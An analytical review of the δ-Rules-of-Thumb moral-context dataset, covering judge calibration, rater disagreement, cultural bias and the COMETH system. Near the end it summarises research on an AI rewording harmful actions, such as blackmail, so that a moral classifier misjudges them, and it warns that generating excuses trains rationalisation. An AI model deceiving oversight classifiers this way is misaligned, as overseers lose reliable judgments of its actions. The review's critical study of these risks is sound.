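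A model whose judgments match people's on the original dilemmas may still respond differently to contexts. GPT-4o-mini matched the survey most often, on 65% of the dilemmas. Across the dilemmas, the shifts in its judgments had rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.50 with the shifts in people's, depending on the kind of context. OpenHermes, a small open model, matched the survey on only 35% of the original dilemmas but reached correlations of 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion. GPT-5.1 matched it on 45%, with correlations of no more than 0.11. With 20 dilemmas, any correlation below about 0.44 could be chance, so the ranking of the models isn't reliable. But the results don't support choosing a judge for δ-Rules-of-Thumb by its accuracy on actions without context.

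Letting models reason before answering made little difference. Sauter and Schirmer repeated the test with reasoning switched on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B. The average shifts changed by at most 1.5 points, except that Qwen's shift in response to consequences fell from 17.5 to 11.6.

### Adding a second verdict to the loop

A before-and-after measure would give each context in δ-Rules-of-Thumb two probabilities instead of a single score. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.95 that lending your mother the car is acceptable. This might rise to 0.98 if she has a job interview and fall to 0.03 if she is drunk. The critic could score both contexts at 0.99, since both have the intended effect. The probabilities before and after would show that only the second context overturns the judgment, so a user could pick out the contexts that do.

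The extra work is manageable because all contexts for an action share a starting verdict. The release would need 115,000 verdicts on bare actions and 578,000 on actions in context. At 60 answers each, as in Contextual MoralChoice, that comes to about 42 million short answers. Delphi outputs its probabilities directly, so it would have to be run on each text only once.

A count of changed verdicts needs a baseline. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, sentences that put the narrator in a better or worse light changed 9% to 12% of verdicts, hardly more than the 7% to 8% changed by trivial details. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test irrelevant changes, so some of the shifts they report may come from adding text, regardless of its content.

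The size of a shift also depends on the judge. Sauter and Schirmer changed the sensitivity of Llama-3.1-8B without retraining it. They recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for dilemmas with and without a context, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the context had a larger effect. Adding this average to the activations made the model respond more strongly to the same contexts, while subtracting it shrank the average shift to zero and then reversed it. General test scores fell by one to three points. Because the same context can have a large effect or none depending on the judge's sensitivity, researchers have to calibrate the judge against people before its count of overturned judgments means much.

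Using the measure as a filter would be riskier than publishing it alongside each context. A loop that kept only contexts that overturn a judgment would favour borderline actions, whose judgments are easily overturned, and extreme circumstances, which can overturn almost any judgment. It would also discard contexts that matter but aren't decisive, such as the job interview. Training could still use the measure to label examples as "shift" or "overturn", so that the student learns the difference and can be asked for either.

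People could provide a first estimate for the existing dataset with little effort by judging its actions in context. Social-Chem-101 already supplies a verdict for each bare action, such as "it's rude" for flaking out on someone, and Rao and colleagues print these verdicts next to their example contexts. Nobody has asked whether flaking out is still rude in the given context. However, each original verdict comes from a single crowdworker with a particular situation in mind, so a careful study would collect new verdicts with and without the context.

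An evaluation could ask different people about the two versions, as Sauter and Schirmer did, so that nobody adjusts the second answer to fit the first. This would show whether the majority changes sides. Asking the same people twice, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with imagined answers, would instead show how many individuals change their minds. For 200 contexts with 20 people per version, the first design would need 8,000 ratings, less than a seventh of the number used for the critic. The share of people giving each answer would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough for the drunk mother example but not for actions on which people are almost evenly split.

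## Disagreement, culture and actions no context should excuse

People often disagree about whether a context changes how acceptable an action is. When crowdworkers evaluated the models' contexts and the released dataset, all three raters agreed on a context's validity 57% of the time, and at least two agreed 82% of the time. Rao and colleagues had expected less agreement on validity than on grammar, because moral judgment is subjective. They trust the labels produced by the three raters' vote.

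Raters could say that a context had a significant effect, had a slight effect or was invalid. In the remaining 18% of cases, each rater apparently chose a different answer. Rao and colleagues then counted both kinds of effect as "valid", so two of the three raters in these cases agreed that the context was valid and disagreed only about the size of its effect.

The 18% is surprisingly high. Two-to-one splits occurred in 25% of cases, and if raters are drawn at random from the same pool, three different answers should be at most a third as common as that. The form may have had more options than the paper describes, or some ratings may have been missing. For comparison, Rudinger and colleagues had three people rate each human-written context in a sample from δ-NLI. They reached no majority on 10% of the contexts meant to undermine a social norm and 6% of those meant to support one.

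*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) used only items with at least four ratings, because a lone dissenter may have clicked the wrong button. If each rater misclicks 1% of the time, one misclick among three ratings is about 100 times as likely as two.

However, slips can't explain most of the disagreement in δ-Rules-of-Thumb. On language quality and on the rationales, all three raters agreed more than 90% of the time. Even if every disagreement on those questions was a slip, each rater slipped only about 3.5% of the time, since 0.965³ is about 0.90. To reduce full agreement to 57%, each rater would have had to slip on about 17% of the contexts. More likely, they held different moral views, imagined different situations or drew the line between slight and significant in different places. Three ratings per context are too few to distinguish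 these explanations.

### What a majority vote removes

The critic learned from majority votes, so a context that two of three raters accepted received the same label as one that all three accepted. Let q be the share of people who would call a context valid. The probability that at least two of three random raters do so is

3q² − 2q³.

If 20% of people accept a context, it wins a majority vote of three raters only 10% of the time. If 90% accept it, it wins 97% of the time. Voting therefore makes the majority view look more widely shared than it is. Requiring unanimity, as Rao and colleagues did for the critic's validation and test data, excludes minority views even more often. All three raters would hold a view shared by 20% of people less than 1% of the time.

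*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers label data, argues that majority voting silences minorities on subjective questions. It also criticizes the usual measures of agreement, because a project can improve its scores by dropping the people or items that cause disagreement. Unanimous test items can also hide a model's weaknesses. According to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models that decide who should receive a scarce organ may match people on clear cases but differ sharply from them on contested ones. The critic's published accuracy covers only clear cases.

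Removing raters with unusual answers is a risky alternative. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three methods that aim to detect careless raters by their answers. Most careless raters answered much like good ones, so the methods risked removing honest people with minority opinions instead. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to separate random errors from disagreements between groups, and keeps the disagreements. Models trained on the resulting labels did better than models trained on labels combined in the usual way. Rao and colleagues don't describe their raters' backgrounds, so nobody could apply this method to the published ratings.

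### Contested contexts and the stricter threshold

The threshold of 0.96 probably removed contested contexts first and left the obvious ones, though nobody has measured this. Suppose the critic predicted the outcome of a three-person vote perfectly. By the formula above, a context would score over 0.8 if at least 71% of people accepted it, but over 0.96 only if at least 88% did.

In an invented example, the action is "skipping your cousin's wedding". Nearly everyone would find it more acceptable if you were in hospital. If your cousin were marrying outside the family's religion, some people would find it more acceptable and others less. A strict threshold would keep the hospital context and might drop the interfaith one under either label. The dataset would then suggest that people agree about which circumstances matter, partly because the filter had removed the ones they disagree about.

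The real critic may not work this way, because its scores are poor estimates of probability. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined reward models, which give a chatbot's answers scores that predict how much people will like them. The gap between two answers' scores was about as large when people disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. This was true even of models trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's. If the critic's scores are also as high for contested contexts as for others, raising the threshold may not remove more of the contested ones than of the others.

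In *PADMÉ* (2026), filtering pairs of examples with AI judges raised agreement on the labels, but people did not feel significantly more confident about the pairs that either judge kept. Agreement and confidence are related, since people agreed more often when they all felt certain, but a filter can apparently raise agreement without raising confidence.

Rao and colleagues could use ratings they already have to test whether the 0.96 threshold favours consensus. They removed contested contexts from the critic's validation and test data, so the critic never trained on them. The threshold does favour consensus if those contexts rarely score above 0.96 and unanimously accepted ones often do.

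### Whose moral views the data contain

δ-Rules-of-Thumb takes its actions from Social-Chem-101, so it covers actions that some English-speaking Americans and Reddit users thought worth judging. But its judgments about contexts come from GPT-3, the student models and the critic's raters, and its cultural slant can therefore differ from Social-Chem-101's.

There is some evidence that models pick up the morals of the people who label their data. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave standard moral questionnaires to Delphi, which was trained largely on Social-Chem-101 to predict moral verdicts. Delphi ranked personal autonomy above both community and religious purity, and care and fairness above loyalty and authority. It agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally and with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good.

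Surveys find similar priorities among younger and more liberal Americans. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the website where both Social-Chem-101 and δ-Rules-of-Thumb recruited people, tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than the US population. The match is suggestive, but Fraser and colleagues had to adapt the questionnaires heavily. Delphi agreed with nearly every statement about loyalty or fairness, so they measured how consistently it rejected mild denials such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history."

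Rao and colleagues looked for cultural bias in their final student with a single action, "not having freedom of speech in" a named country. They asked for a context that makes this less acceptable. The results are slightly shortened here:

| Country | Generated context |
|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Japan | in a workplace setting |
| Thailand, Korea, Russia | a country with a history of human rights abuses |
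| China | the government is using its power to oppress citizens |
| India | people are expressing their opinions on controversial topics |

Rao and colleagues think this may reflect a Western-centric bias in the student, probably inherited from GPT-3. The student's output describes the lack of free speech as a problem at work for some countries and as part of a pattern of abuse for others. One could attribute a history of human rights abuses to every country in the table, but the output mentions it for only three.

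Eight prompts about one action can't show how widespread the bias is. Japan is grouped with the United States, so the split isn't simply Western against non-Western. "Korea" could mean either of two countries with very different records on free speech. Some of the differences may reflect facts. Where the law protects free speech, work is one of the more likely places for people to lack it, whereas in China the government is an obvious reason they would. The table gives only one context per country, so a small difference in probability could have changed an entry completely.

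A larger test of δ-Rules-of-Thumb would use many actions and sample several contexts for each country. Human raters from those countries could then judge which differences are informative and which are prejudiced. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran a similar test across languages and counted how often models' verdicts on an action changed when the same scenario was presented in a different language. The pattern of disagreement did not systematically depend on whether the scenarios came from English or Chinese datasets.

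### Can a crowd supply moral norms?

A more basic objection is that no survey of crowdworkers, however varied, could settle what is right. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) direct this objection at Delphi in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate because there is a true weight to compare it with. The researchers argue that averaging moral opinions has no such justification and tends to reproduce the status quo. For example, prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and a model trained on local opinion could learn it as a norm.

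Talat and colleagues also reject the defence that Delphi merely describes what people think. When a system responds to a situation with "it's wrong", that response is a prescription, whatever its makers intend. Moral views change through debate, as views on slavery did, and a model that outputs one verdict leaves people with nobody to argue with or hold responsible.

In response to such concerns, Rao and colleagues say that their data contain no absolute verdicts, that they encouraged varied contexts, and that nobody should use the dataset or models for moral advice. The first point has some force, since comparisons are easier to agree on than verdicts. The dataset also puts reasons for and against the same action side by side, which leaves more room for argument than a verdict from Delphi.

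The labels "more ethical" and "less ethical" are themselves moral judgments, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. The wedding example shows that people can disagree about whether a context makes an action more or less ethical, but the release gives only one label for each context. Asking whose judgment a label represents would help more than avoiding verdicts. The prompting method MET does this: it uses questions about whether an action is acceptable to a particular character.

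The rationales don't solve this problem, even though raters accepted 98.5% of them. Raters judged whether a rationale explained the context's effect rather than giving their own reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) compared people's and models' reasons on 500 moral questions. Models often chose the same label as most people but put different weight on considerations such as harm, respect, promises and what someone deserves. A rationale that raters accept may likewise leave out the reason most of them would have given.

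### Polite wording and harmful content

Rao and colleagues also checked 40,000 entries for toxic language with Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.09 and the highest was 0.83. In the high-scoring entries they examined, the action itself was crude, as in "telling someone to f*ck off", and the generated context added little to the score.

This is good evidence that the dataset contains little abusive language, but weaker evidence that the contexts are harmless, because a polite sentence can excuse serious harm. The invented example "He controls her money because he wants to protect her" contains no offensive words. Rao and colleagues mention research that found cultural bias in Perspective API, and they don't claim it can detect every kind of bias.

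### When the model has to find an excuse

GPT-3 and the student models must produce a context for every request and cannot answer that no suitable one exists. The people who wrote contexts for δ-NLI had that option. Each writer was supposed to provide one supporting and one undermining context, but together they supplied about 49,400 supporting contexts for social norms and 46,400 undermining ones. Writers may have declined more often when asked for an undermining context, though removing duplicates could also have caused the difference.

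Rudinger and colleagues also told the people writing the contexts to avoid stereotypes, and warned users that the finished contexts are subjective and often depend on culture. The GPT-3 prompt has no instruction about stereotypes.

In δ-Rules-of-Thumb, the critic can in effect decline a request by rejecting every context for it, but repeated attempts make it less likely that all of them will be rejected. If each bad excuse independently had only a 5% chance of scoring above 0.96, at least one of ten would pass about 40% of the time, and the final student would train on it.

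Rao and colleagues name genocide as an action that perhaps no reasonable context could justify. They leave such cases to future work because Social-Chem-101 covers everyday conduct. Excluding them is fair for a first dataset, but everyday actions can be seriously wrong too. The published examples include "taking advantage of people" and touching a friend's butt, and the loop also prompted for a context that would make each of these more ethical.

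The label "more ethical" adds to the problem, because it also covers contexts that make an action less wrong without making it right. A thief who returns half the money has behaved better than one who keeps it all, but the theft is still wrong, and a reader could easily take the label to mean that it is acceptable.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, describes how an AI system with a bad aim could try to satisfy a moral classifier by rewording the description of its action instead of choosing a better one. It might describe blackmailing a politician as helping him rethink his policies. To test how easily wording misleads a classifier, Fitzgerald edited 333 short stories about moral and immoral actions. Adding phrases that hinted at the wrong verdict, without changing the events, reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99.8% to 77%. The size of the drop may not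 carry over to other classifiers, because Fitzgerald wrote all the edits and some of them stated that the person had behaved morally.

Training a model to write excuses that a critic accepts gives it practice at rationalizing actions. The danger is greatest when the same system invents a circumstance, assumes it is true and then acts on it. A context such as "the friend has been abusive for years" justifies cutting off contact only if the friend really has been abusive, so someone has to check whether that is true.

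Refusing to write exceptions would also cause problems. Fraser and colleagues point out that a rule such as "thou shalt not kill" would need many exceptions, from self-defence to killing a spider. A system that applied only the rule would condemn people who defend themselves. People can examine written exceptions, reject some and add conditions to others. This is harder when a model applies exceptions without stating them.

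Stating exceptions openly seems worth the risk in a research dataset, provided the model can decline to give one. Actions for which every attempt fails could help train it to decline, but people would have to review them first, because the student may have failed to generate a good excuse. A system that gives advice should also check whether a context is true before treating it as a reason, much as ClarifyDelphi generates a question about who is being offered coffee.

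### Learning from how judgments are spread

COMETH, the system that Morlat and colleagues built from their 300 scenarios, keeps some of the disagreement that a majority vote discards. GPT-4 and the researchers wrote 50 scenarios for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and joining an illegal protest.

The 101 participants, most of them French or Spanish, answered "blame", "neutral" or "support" in an online survey in English or French. (The number of women is 48 in the main text and 36 in the appendix.) Each participant was in one of six groups, and each group judged 50 scenarios, so every scenario received about 17 judgments.

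COMETH groups scenarios about the same action if people's judgments of them are spread in a similar way. If R(r) is the share of people who gave answer r to a new scenario, and C(r) is the corresponding share for an existing group, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ_r R(r) log (R(r) / C(r)).

D is zero when the shares are identical. COMETH adds the scenario to the closest group if D is below 0.12 and starts a new group otherwise. It also merges groups that become nearly alike.

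In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn at night. The published shares, next to those of the group COMETH chose, are:

| | Blame | Neutral | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer | 18% | 24% | 59% |
| The group | 8% | 33% | 59% |

With natural logarithms, D is about 0.06, so the farmer belongs to this group. A majority label would be "support" for both, but also for a scenario that nobody blamed. COMETH found four to six groups per action. A standard clustering method found two to four, and often combined scenarios that 40% of people considered immoral with scenarios that 80% considered immoral.

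Some of the extra groups may be due to chance. Morlat and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.12 using artificial samples of 1,000 judgments, in which random variation is tiny. With 17 judgments, about one scenario in eight would exceed the threshold even if people in general judged it exactly like the rest of its group.

To predict judgments of new scenarios, COMETH uses a language model to list features that the scenarios in each group share, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night". It learns how much weight to give each feature, assigns the new scenario to a group and predicts that group's most common answer. Morlat and colleagues report that these predictions match the majority's judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when they ask the language models directly.

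The claim that COMETH doubles performance depends on models that often failed to answer in the required format. Llama 8B failed in 20% to 55% of cases, depending on the prompt. Subtracting the published failure rates from the match rates gives an average of 30%, so the headline figure apparently counts a failure as a wrong answer. Qwen 80B never failed, and its match rate rose only from 45% to 59%. The table averages its results over the prompts.

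| Action | Qwen asked directly | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |

COMETH helped greatly with three actions and did worse than a direct question on the other three. It had also learned from people's judgments of other scenarios about the same action, an advantage Qwen did not have. Its features may simply describe killing and stealing better than lying.

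These results don't show whether COMETH can predict disagreement, because the score uses the majority's answer. Morlat and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Russo and colleagues use a more suitable measure for moral dilemmas, the difference between the share of people and the share of a model's answers that call an action acceptable. If 55% of people accept an action and a model accepts it 95% of the time, the majority labels match, but the shares differ by 40 percentage points.

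Collecting 17 judgments for every context in δ-Rules-of-Thumb would take almost 10 million ratings. Without new ratings, the critic could use the three judgments per context already in its data to learn the share of raters who accepted a context (0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1) instead of the majority label. Three raters give a rough estimate for a single context, but the errors would partly cancel out over 20,000 contexts. A well-calibrated score of 0.8 would then mean that about 80% of people accept the context, and the release could include contested contexts with their scores instead of dropping them.
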